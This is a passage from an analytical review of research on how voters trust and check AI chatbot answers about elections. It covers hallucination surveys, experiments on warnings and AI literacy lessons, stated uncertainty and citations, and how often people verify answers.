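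It is also unclear whether trust in the guide tracked its accuracy, because the reported results include ratings and attitudes but no error rate. The ratings may well have been deserved, since Ballotpedia lists candidates race by race, which should help with the omissions that States United found in ChatGPT's answers. But the Saarland participants also gave high ratings to a chatbot with no vetted sources. If people rate chatbots about equally with and without vetted sources, their trust has what Lee and See would call low resolution, meaning that it barely changes when the system improves. The two studies used different questions in different countries, so they can only raise this possibility. A direct test would randomly assign voters to use the same model with or without the vetted documents, then measure both the accuracy of its answers and the voters' ratings.

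The American team plans something similar. It is now working with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose assistant answers voters' questions about their own ballots using data from Democracy Works, Ballotpedia and Congress.gov. The team intends to test the assistant on voters and to compare its accuracy and neutrality with those of leading LLMs. VoteMate's chief executive and a director of Ballotpedia are on the team, so an audit by outsiders would be more convincing.

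### What users of a restricted chatbot got right

Another Californian experiment tested people's knowledge rather than their opinions of the chatbot. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) recruited 1,463 voters in October 2024 and assigned each to one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half received the relevant part of the state's official voter guide. The other half could question BallotBot, a version of GPT-4o mini that drew on the same text. Everyone then took a quiz, during which they could consult their source.

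The two groups did equally well on basic questions, whose answers were near the beginning of the guide. On questions that required reading further, BallotBot users were 18% more accurate and took 10% less time. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer, though the two groups' overall confidence was about the same.

The people who read the official text themselves were more overconfident than the BallotBot users, contrary to the worry that a chatbot's fluent answers make people overconfident. Perhaps the readers skimmed the text and believed they had understood it, while BallotBot users got answers to the questions they had asked. However, Ash and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own quiz answers, not their ability to tell when a chatbot is wrong. The advantage of using BallotBot also faded, and when both groups took a similar quiz a week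 later without their sources, their average scores did not differ.

The experiment shows that a restricted chatbot can be a better way to get information from an official document than reading the document itself, which is useful in a state whose guide ran to 144 pages. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) similarly found that a chatbot drawing on official party documents taught young adults where parties stood, though it had weaker effects on which party they preferred. Neither result shows that the restriction caused these benefits. Ash and colleagues compared BallotBot with the guide, not with an ordinary chatbot, and in the British trial ordinary chatbots without any documents also left people better informed.

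Vetted sources can also contain false claims. California's guide includes an impartial analysis of each measure, but also arguments and rebuttals that the two campaigns submit. A chatbot can quote one of these arguments accurately and still mislead a voter if it leaves out the words "supporters argue". Citing the official guide would then make the claim look more reliable than it is, and a voter who followed the link would find the same claim there.

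## What people say they do after meeting a hallucination

Ryser and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users about errors they had already come across in everyday use, though not about elections. Two-thirds had noticed at least one hallucination, but about half of all those surveyed reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust in chatbots. The Saarland interviewees could not recall a false answer from the chatbot they had tried.

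Between December 2024 and January 2025, 192 people completed the online questionnaire, 65% of them in Germany and 29% in Switzerland. Most of the questions were open-ended. Five people had never used an LLM, so the results describe the other 187:

| Answer | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Knew that hallucinations exist | 82% |
| Had noticed one | 68% |
| Had not noticed one | 18% |
| Not sure | 14% |
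| Trust unchanged | 49% |
| Trust slightly lower | 20% |
| Trust much lower | 31% |

Unchanged trust could be high or low. One participant had been very sceptical from the start, while another put their trust at 90% to 95%. The 49% who reported unchanged trust may also include many people who had not knowingly met a hallucination. Among those who had, the share could range from a quarter, if everyone who had not met one reported unchanged trust, to 72%, if none of them did. Ryser and colleagues published the anonymised answers, so others should be able to work out the real figure.

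Some participants lost trust when they saw the survey's example of a hallucination. One wrote that they now felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether. These reactions make the survey a less reliable record of past experience, but they show how learning about hallucinations can affect someone who had not known of them. Nobody asked these participants again a month later, so the effect may not have lasted.

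People may also expect to react more strongly than they do. In the BBC's *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, 84% of British adults said that a factual error in an AI summary would greatly affect their trust in it. Only 31% of Ryser and colleagues' users reported a large fall in trust. The two questions differ, though, and someone can stop believing a faulty summary but still trust the program that wrote it.

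### Trust according to relevance

Ryser and colleagues' main idea is "trust according to relevance", meaning that people trust a chatbot less when an error would matter more. One participant trusted ChatGPT's information 100% when errors were acceptable, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. Another relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important, complex questions in unfamiliar fields.

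About 11% of participants described adjusting their trust in this way, and 25% described checking answers according to the likely consequences of an error. The true shares may be higher, because people answering an open-ended question mention only what occurs to them.

Taken literally, the first participant's percentages make little sense. An answer is no less likely to be right because the reader needs it for a university essay. What should change with the stakes is whether the reader checks it, which is worthwhile when:

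chance of an error × cost of acting on the error > cost of checking

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and checking one takes three minutes. Checking is then worthwhile whenever acting on a wrong answer would waste more than 30 minutes. By that measure, a fact in an essay can be worth checking, but most trivia isn't. The participant probably meant something like how readily they would use an answer without checking it. If so, the stakes change their reliance rather than their trust, in Lee and See's terms.

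A person can respond sensibly to the stakes and still badly misjudge the chance of an error. Someone who thinks 1% of answers are wrong, when 10% are, will check only if a mistake would waste more than five hours.

### What people changed, and what alerted them

Few participants described giving up ChatGPT. Ryser and colleagues counted two who used it less as a supporting tool. Others went back to ordinary web searches for information, or became more suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. However, a sample made up almost entirely of users tends to miss people who stopped using chatbots after a bad answer.

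More people reported checking a chatbot's answers than giving it up. Some 38% said they always checked ChatGPT's answers, 51% that they did so depending on the situation, and 11% that they never did. These figures look high beside a survey from the same winter by the consulting firm EY, in which 27% of German users said they checked AI output, according to dpa-AFX's *Umfrage* (2025). Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants claimed to check everything but accepted ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. Similarly, the Saarland student who always consulted several sources looked only at the percentages in his voting advice.

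Of the people who had noticed a hallucination, 58% recognised it mainly by poor-quality content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers. Another 5%, or about six people, mentioned intuition or common sense. Other participants used intuition to decide what to check, including one who followed their "gut instinct" when an answer seemed strange.

Ryser and colleagues define intuition as a fast judgement based on experience, and add it to the factors that shape trust in LLMs. They recommend using intuition especially when a person cannot check an answer, but warn that it can create unwarranted confidence.

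This recommendation goes further than their evidence. Participants could describe only the hallucinations that had felt wrong, so their accounts cannot show how often intuition works. Intuition also seems a poor way to check claims about voting rules, because people learn what is plausible through practice and feedback, and most voters deal with registration deadlines too rarely to get much of either.

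### What this would mean for election questions

If voters behave like these participants, they probably check the date of an election more often than an account of a party's history. A wrong date could make them miss the vote, while a mistake about the party's founding would probably not affect them. This is an inference, since Ryser and colleagues did not ask about voting.

One participant said they were more likely to check an answer if an error would have a large impact, if they could not judge the answer from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. The first two conditions apply to a registration deadline, but the third rarely helps. A wrong deadline usually looks as reasonable as the right one, so voters have to recognise the stakes on their own.

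That is easy for a deadline but harder for a rule the voter has never heard of. In ISD's audit, most answers to general questions about voting by mail in Utah did not mention the identification number that voters must write on their ballot. Someone who reads such an answer cannot consider what would happen if they forgot the number.

The importance of a question is also a poor guide to whether a chatbot will answer it correctly. A chatbot is more likely to be wrong about a minor council candidate's record than about a large party's history, but a voter who decides what to check only by importance may check both equally.

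The closest evidence on politics is *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025), a survey of about 12,000 people in six countries. About half of those who had seen AI summaries in the previous week trusted them. In open-ended comments, many said they checked the summaries against other sources, especially on health or politics. This fits the idea that trust depends on relevance, but Simon and colleagues do not say how many people made such comments, and the ones they quote about checking do not mention politics.

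One of their other results fits less well with the idea that doubt leads people to check. Among people who trusted AI summaries, 46% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. Simon and colleagues suggest that people click to learn more, or that they come to trust the summaries because the sources support them. Some of those who distrust the summaries may also skip them.

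### Whether these users calibrated their trust

Ryser and colleagues found that 51% of users reported a loss of trust. That is hard to reconcile with the words "not lost" in their conclusion that trust was "not lost, but recalibrated".

The survey shows that many people adjust their trust and their habits after learning about hallucinations. It is unknown whether these changes brought their trust closer to ChatGPT's accuracy, because nobody scored the answers they had received. The participant who trusted important answers 70–80%, for example, may have been too trusting or too cautious.

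The participants may also have been unusually alert to errors. Ryser and colleagues recruited them through their own university's channels, LinkedIn and email. Nearly four in five used an LLM at least weekly, and a third paid for a subscription. A larger sample does not correct for how people were recruited, although Ryser and colleagues argue that the number and variety of participants make the results representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds.

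*Internet-Suche im Wandel* (2025), a representative telephone survey by the German digital industry association Bitkom, found that 42% of people who searched for information with AI said they had received false or invented answers. In comparison, 68% of Ryser and colleagues' users had noticed a hallucination. The questions were not identical, and people were using newer models by the time of Bitkom's survey in autumn 2025. Still, the gap of 26 percentage points is consistent with the university's contacts being better than most people at noticing errors.

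### The errors that people do not notice

People can learn only from the errors they notice, so their experience makes a chatbot look more accurate than it is:

error rate the user sees = actual error rate × share of errors noticed

For example, 12% of the English answers in ISD's audit were outdated or wrong. A user who received 100 such answers and judged the chatbot by the errors they noticed would reach these conclusions:

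| Share of errors noticed | Errors noticed | Accuracy the user infers | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 88% | 88% |
| Half | 6 | 94% | 88% |
| A quarter | 3 | 97% | 88% |
| None | 0 | 100% | 88% |

The user in the third row has correctly counted the errors they noticed and still overestimates the chatbot's accuracy by nine points. Even after 1,000 answers with the same share of errors noticed, the user would still infer an accuracy of 97%, but with more confidence.

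Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants checked only the answers that seemed wrong. This leaves most of this bias in place because convincing errors never get counted. Checking a few answers chosen at random, including convincing ones, would give a fairer estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong.

The bias should be greatest on subjects the user knows least about. A nurse may catch most of a chatbot's mistakes about nursing and none of its mistakes about a county election, so the chatbot will seem more reliable on the election. The participant who refused to trust ChatGPT on important questions outside their knowledge was in effect correcting for this bias.

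People sometimes reject a right answer and count it as an error, which makes them underestimate a chatbot's accuracy. To cancel out the bias in the third row, though, the user would have to reject about one right answer in ten. News stories about absurd hallucinations and memories of models that have since been replaced can also make people too wary. Unnoticed errors are therefore a reason to expect overtrust from personal experience, but they do not prove that people overtrust chatbots overall.

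YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, a survey from the summer of 2025, found lower trust in chatbots among people who noticed errors more often. Among people who used AI to find facts, 21% of those who often noticed hallucinations rated their trust in chatbots at 6 out of 10 or higher, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never noticed them. Noticing errors may reduce trust, but people who distrust chatbots probably also look harder for mistakes.

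Of the people who used AI for facts every day, 11% had never noticed an error. Most of them must have received at least one. If 5% of answers were wrong, someone who asked one question a day for three months would have about a 1% chance of getting no wrong answers.

People who miss a chatbot's errors can also come to think they are good at spotting them, because they have little reason to doubt their judgement. In a 2026 poll by the health research group KFF, 56% of Americans who used AI at least monthly for health information were confident that they could tell what was true, according to Good Morning America. The poll asked about their confidence, so that figure could include people who had missed every false answer.

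### How many people know about hallucinations

National surveys from 2025 and 2026, which measure awareness in different ways, suggest that it is widespread but less common than the 82% among Ryser and colleagues' users. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Only 51% chose the right meaning of "hallucination". Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI.

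Mishra concludes that half the public does not know that AI can make things up. That probably understates awareness, since people can know that chatbots give false answers without knowing the term "hallucination". According to Pew Research Center, about half of American adults who got news from chatbots in the same month at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz 2026* (2026), 41% of people in Germany were worried about AI giving false results, but people can know about such errors without worrying about them.

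| Source | Who answered | What the question measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra | American adults, August 2025 | Knew the meaning of "hallucination" | 51% |
| Pew Research Center | Americans who get news from chatbots, August 2025 | At least sometimes saw news they thought inaccurate | About half |
| YouGov | Britons who use AI to find facts, summer 2025 | Noticed hallucinations, however rarely | 56% |
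| Bitkom | Germans who search with AI, autumn 2025 | Had received false or invented answers | 42% |
| Bitkom | People in Germany, 2026 | Worried about false results | 41% |

The three figures for noticed errors are minimums for how many users know that chatbots can give false answers. Anyone who has noticed a false answer knows this, and other users know it only from the news or from friends.

People can also know that chatbots make errors without knowing why. In the data Mishra analysed, 45% of adults believed that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and only 28% knew that it predicts which words should come next. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants did not check ChatGPT's answers because they assumed the information came from "valid Google sources". This belief is less wrong now that some chatbots search the web, but a person who holds it may still blame a false answer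 on a bad source and not realise that the model could have made it up.

In Mishra's analysis, 52% of non-users and 49% of users knew what "hallucination" meant, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is rough evidence that awareness doesn't keep people away from chatbots, since if it did, we would expect non-users to know the word much more often than users. Awareness could still put some people off if others learned about hallucinations by using chatbots, because the two effects would cancel out.

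## Whether warnings make people better judges of an answer

Experiments that randomly assign a warning give the best evidence of how knowing about chatbot errors affects people's judgement. In an early experiment, the warning lowered people's belief in false answers but not in true ones, though later experiments have been less encouraging.

### An early success

For *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: one genuine, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. One question was about the colour of the sun seen from space. The genuine answer was white, the minor hallucination was pale violet, and the major hallucination was neon green, which space agencies had supposedly kept secret.

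The 419 American participants each rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half of them saw a warning with every answer. It was modelled on ChatGPT's own notice and mentioned possible "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| Type of answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
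| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | +0.02 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | −0.16 |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | −0.26 |

The warning seems to have made people better at telling which answers were genuine. If it had only made them warier, their ratings of genuine answers should have fallen too. Those ratings were about 4 out of 5, so they had room to fall, but the published test statistics suggest that any fall was smaller than about 0.1 points.

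The improvement was modest, however. Participants detected 32% of the minor hallucinations with the warning and 25% without it. For major hallucinations, the figures were 57% and 48%.

The study's design also made the warning more likely to help. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so suspicion was justified far more often than it would be with a real chatbot. The false answers also contained clues that an alert reader could look for, because GPT-3.5 had embellished them with words like "surprisingly" and talk of secrets. A wrong registration deadline seldom comes with such clues. Nahar and colleagues note that extra motivation doesn't help people who lack the ability or knowledge to spot an error.

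Before rating each answer, participants could click buttons to like, dislike or share it. The warning raised dislikes from 27% to 31% of answers, and the increase came from dislikes of hallucinated answers. It had no detectable effect on likes or shares. Participants shared few answers of any kind, from 15% of the genuine answers to 11% of the major hallucinations, so the warning had little sharing to prevent. People also share things for reasons other than accuracy, so a voter may doubt a story about a candidate and still pass it on.

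### Notices that stay on the screen

ChatGPT's notice has since become "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this wording on 186 medical students. Each student read three cases that each fitted two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis per case. Feedback attributed to ChatGPT then argued for the other diagnosis. Students switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

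"Fail" is a strong word for this result, because the 95% interval for the notice's effect includes both halving and doubling the odds of switching. Kıyak and colleagues also point out that the students took so little of ChatGPT's advice that a notice could hardly have reduced it further. The researchers made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so the experiment measured willingness to follow ChatGPT rather than the ability to tell good advice from bad.

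Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how well people judge a chatbot's answers. They asked 400 people to solve two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

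The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway toward it. The last two columns give discrimination (d′) and caution (c), calculated from these shares.

| Task | Reminder | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | No | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
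| Logic | Yes | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Jars | No | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars | Yes | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |

The reminder made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones on logic problems. With photographs of jars, it made them trust the estimates less but no better at judging them. This may be because readers can go back over a logical argument and find the flaw, whereas a photograph gives them little to test an estimate against. A registration deadline is closer to the jar estimate, since rereading the answer won't show a voter whether the date is right.

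The logic result is also less secure than it looks. Bo and colleagues tested three aids, including the reminder, and made 12 comparisons of how much more often people followed good advice than bad. Only the logic result was statistically significant (p = 0.04). If none of the aids worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the 12 would still be significant nearly half the time.

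Urging people more forcefully to be sceptical may not help. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of AI advice on classifying images. The advice got worse during the experiment. According to TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, the instruction did not improve performance and tended to worsen it.

Another image experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), had a more favourable result in its second phase. In the first phase, on images for which the AI gave wrong advice, people who had been warned about AI error made mistakes 32% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had not been warned. In the second phase, the error rates on images of the same kind were 15% for the warned group and 24% for the unwarned group. The warning may therefore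 do more to stop people from adopting an AI's bias than to stop them from following a wrong answer in the moment.

### Whether people stop noticing

Warnings could become less effective if users see them repeatedly. A user who spots only 3 errors in 100 answers sees the warning 97 times for no apparent reason, and may learn to ignore it. Bo and colleagues warn of this "alarm fatigue" and suggest varying the wording or showing a warning only where errors are especially common, but they did not test whether their own reminder became less effective.

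In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) suggests that people have already learned to overlook AI disclaimers. In this small study, 52 people each rated about ten short passages on finance, health or AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and its placement made no significant difference to these ratings.

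This is poor evidence of habituation. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even for passages without one, only slightly below the 3.23 to 3.40 for passages with one. They apparently reported being influenced by something they had not seen, so their ratings can't show how much they noticed. Todkar also did not compare the same people before and after repeated exposure. One participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. If many people react this way, a notice could raise trust in false answers, but a few comments can't show how common the reaction is.

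In the other experiments, too, many people in the groups without a warning had probably already seen one, because ChatGPT was displaying a notice in 2023. The experiments therefore mostly measure the effect of one more reminder. They may understate the effect of a first warning on someone who has never heard of hallucinations, like the participants in Ryser and colleagues' survey who were shaken by a single example.

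### Short lessons in AI literacy

Unlike a one-line notice, a lesson can explain why chatbots make errors and what to look for. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it well. The students then worked on eight mathematical puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of which was wrong.

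Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they accepted only 63% of the right advice, compared with 81%, and that difference was statistically significant. Their d′ was about 0.37, against 0.73 for the other group, so if anything the longer text made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. The drop in d′ is uncertain because there were so few students, but the results show no sign of the improvement that Nahar and colleagues found.

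The lesson may have been too short, since students spent only about three and a half minutes longer on it than the others did on the introduction. They reported learning more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. Students who took longer over their decisions accepted less advice, both wrong and right, so taking longer did not clearly improve their judgement either.

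A longer lesson with practice did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on how LLMs work and fail. In the workshop, pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer and asking again. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information, which led to poor answers.

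Pupils who took the workshop used 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. But they used nearly as many of the good prompts (74% compared with 79%). When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

The researchers could not assign pupils individually, so whole classes attended or missed the workshop according to their timetables, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended but were absent for the test. Two days is also too short to show whether the skills last. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against other sources. It might help a voter notice that an answer about postal voting does not cover their situation, but it would be less useful for spotting a wrong date.

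AI training doesn't fully protect people from being misled by a chatbot's errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. Since all the physicians had the training, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

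### Doubt about a particular answer

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of 18 studies, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. They describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-written false claims.

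Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. The review also covers work by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions of failures helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three tasks. For elections, the equivalent would be warning voters that a chatbot may be wrong about lists of candidates or recently changed rules.

A chatbot can also say how sure it is of a particular answer, which researchers call verbalised uncertainty. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording.

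Readers may miss subtler warnings, such as tentative wording. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot, some worded confidently and others tentatively ("It's probably just eye strain"). When people were asked whether the chatbot sounded confident, their ratings for accurate advice averaged 5.4 out of 7 with confident wording and 5.3 with tentative wording. For inaccurate advice, the averages were 4.0 and 4.1. People seem to have thought the chatbot sounded confident when they found its advice plausible, however it was worded. Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. However, the study did not vary accuracy, wording and disclaimers independently, so it can't separate their effects.

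### When a chatbot's doubt is useful

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 20. If the doubt is unrelated to the errors, about 2 of the 20 doubtful answers will be wrong, along with about 8 of the other 80. A voter who checks only the doubtful answers will find about as many errors as if they had checked 20 answers at random. They may also trust the other 80 more than before, although about 10% of those are wrong.

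If the voter is more likely to doubt wrong answers than correct ones, perhaps 8 of the 20 answers they doubt are wrong and only 2 of the other 80. The same amount of checking now finds 8 errors, and the answers the voter leaves unchecked are 97.5% accurate.

Models have often been poor at stating how certain they are. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a research survey, describes a study in which models overstated their certainty and no single method corrected this across models. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that models' statements of certainty depend heavily on the subject and context of the conversation. Training may be part of the cause, because developers tune models on people's preferences, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that people prefer answers that sound certain. The test scoring that Kalai and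 colleagues criticise also pushes models towards sounding certain.

Newer models may be better calibrated, but those in ISD's audit still often sounded more certain than the voting rules justified. Developers could train models directly to express useful doubt. LACIE, one method in the 2026 survey, uses a simulated listener who accepts or rejects each answer. It rewards the model when the listener accepts a right answer and penalizes it when the listener accepts a wrong one or rejects a right one.

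### Combining doubt with citations

Readers can check an answer that seems doubtful if it cites sources. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, while explanations made them rely more on both.

Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested citations and expressions of doubt together, but with only six participants. They answered trivia questions with the help of a chatbot that was right half the time. Half of its answers began with "I'm not sure". Each answer had a citation that either supported it or led to an unrelated page. Participants could open the source before deciding whether to accept the answer.

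They opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% of the time when it did not. They also adopted fewer of the doubtful answers:

| Citation | Adopted without "I'm not sure" | Adopted with "I'm not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the answer | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Led to an unrelated page | 60.0% | 50.0% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that doubt mainly discourages people from adopting answers with bad citations, but their evidence is a difference of two answers. Each percentage is based on 60 decisions, and adoption fell by four answers in the first row and six in the second.

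The paper also doesn't show whether doubt helped people reject wrong answers, because it reports how often people adopted answers by type of citation, not by whether the answer was right. An answer can be right even if its citation links to nothing useful. The researchers also added "I'm not sure" to answers regardless of whether they were right, so the phrase could prompt people to check but gave them no way to know which answers were wrong.

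Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. After opening the source, participants adopted 58% of the answers with a supporting citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one. If these are simple totals, people who did not open the source must have adopted about 62% of the answers with a supporting citation and 99% of those with an unrelated one. That makes little sense, because people who had not opened the source had no reason to prefer the unrelated citations. The increase in checking is the most interesting result, but it needs to be tested in a much larger experiment.

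### No tests with election questions

None of the experiments described above on notices, lessons or stated doubt is known to have used questions about voting. Nahar and colleagues deliberately left out politics and other polarising topics, and most of the others used medicine, logic, mathematics, science or trivia. Blanchard and colleagues' review of 18 studies lists only one as political. That study measured how far GPT-4 could change people's opinions in debates, and it introduced no errors for people to detect.

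The results may not carry over to politics. Nahar and colleagues' participants were better at recognising genuine answers than false ones, whereas earlier studies of fake news on polarising topics found the opposite. A warning might also give partisans an excuse to dismiss accurate answers they dislike. That is less likely with answers about polling places or deadlines, where voters have no side to take.

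### Cheap protection or a transfer of responsibility

Notices cost almost nothing, and a company can add one without improving its model. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the warning helped people without lowering their belief in true answers. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the reminder did not significantly reduce the use of good advice. Even a small benefit could prevent many mistakes across millions of users. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that people who understand a system's abilities and limits can better decide when to rely on it.

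One objection to warnings is that they can lead people to reject correct answers. If voters reacted like Puppart and Aru's students, and 12% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, they would reject about 16 more right answers out of every 100 and avoid about one wrong one. This loss is real but uncertain, since the estimate comes from one small experiment that used a lesson rather than a notice. The loss would also be much smaller if voters looked up the answers they rejected.

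The other objection is that a notice leaves users to deal with errors that the company is better placed to prevent. Blanchard and colleagues observe that companies may use disclosure to limit their liability, but that it seems to offer little protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have been stricter with professionals who use AI, and have punished lawyers for filing citations it invented. But lawyers are trained and obliged to check their citations, so these cases are a poor model for voters. Companies also weaken their notices when they advertise a chatbot as reliable.

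These objections do little to justify removing a notice, though they are good reasons not to treat it as a substitute for accurate answers. A better notice would tell voters which questions are risky and how often the chatbot gets them wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* suggests giving the public simple summaries of how well a system can be expected to perform.

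## When people check an answer and when they do not

Chatbot companies and researchers advise people to check what a chatbot tells them. A voter who gets a registration deadline from a chatbot can open the page it cites, go to the election office's website, search the web, ask a second chatbot, or ask the same one again. These checks differ in how much effort they take and how likely they are to repeat any mistake in the first answer.

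### Which checks are independent

A check is useful only if it can come out differently when the first answer is wrong.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cited page | Claims that the page does not support | Mistakes on the page itself |
| Go to the election office's site | Almost any error about voting rules | Rules on an official page that is out of date |
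| Search the web | Errors that other websites do not share | Mistakes that the results or an AI summary repeat |
| Ask a second chatbot | Errors peculiar to the first one | Errors that several models have in common |
| Ask the same chatbot again | Guesses that change between attempts | Errors that the model makes every time |

The election office's site is the most independent check, because no chatbot wrote or chose it. Many answers don't link to it, so voters often have to find it themselves. Someone else wrote the pages a chatbot cites, but they are less independent because the chatbot selected them. Opening the hobbyist's website behind ChatGPT's error about Burke County, for example, would only have confirmed the wrong district.

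Two chatbots that agree may both be wrong, because they are trained on similar text and find many of the same pages when they search. In ISD's audit, five of the six models gave the same wrong period for fixing a signature in Arizona. A voter who picked two of the six at random would have had a two-in-three chance of getting that wrong answer from both.

When a chatbot is asked the same question twice, a changed answer is a good reason for doubt, but a repeated answer is only a weak reason for confidence. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so anyone who repeated the question would have seen that it was guessing. However, a model that learned an outdated rule in training will probably give the same rule again.

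The wording of a question or search also matters. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites earlier research in which AI systems were more likely to accept a falsehood when the question assumed it was true. According to *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), recent work suggests that searching can strengthen people's belief in a misleading news story, particularly when they search with the story's own words. Typing "voter registration deadline Ohio" is therefore a better check than pasting in the chatbot's sentence.

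### How often people check

The most detailed record of checking is in *The Decision to Verify*, by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026). They asked 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, which included working links and was wrong half the time. Participants could write to the chatbot, press a button for Google results or use any other source, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

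| What participants did over the six questions | Share |
|---|---|
| Opened ordinary web pages for all six | 41% |
| Opened ordinary web pages for some | 27% |
| Opened ordinary web pages for none | 32% |
| Opened another chatbot or an AI summary at least once | About 40% |
| Wrote to the chatbot at least once | About 40% |

On any one question, 62% to 64% of participants opened something outside the chatbot. People probably check less often in everyday use. Participants had a search button under every question and knew that the extension was recording them, and many people left the study rather than install it. Yazan and colleagues also excluded people who had accepted every answer and finished within five minutes, which removed some of those who checked least. The count of ordinary pages includes Google's results, so some participants may have read only the list of links.

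Participants rarely used the chatbot's own links, which made up 1% of the ordinary pages they opened. Pew's browsing records from March 2025 show a similar pattern outside an experiment. Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary on about 1% of the visits in which they saw a summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary.

People's descriptions of their own checking habits match the logs poorly. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 of the 199 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Yet only 54 opened ordinary web pages for some questions and not for others. Nearly all the rest had a fixed habit, though some may have varied their use of AI sources. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, half the users said that whether they checked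 depended on the situation, but logs of their behaviour might have differed just as much from what they said.

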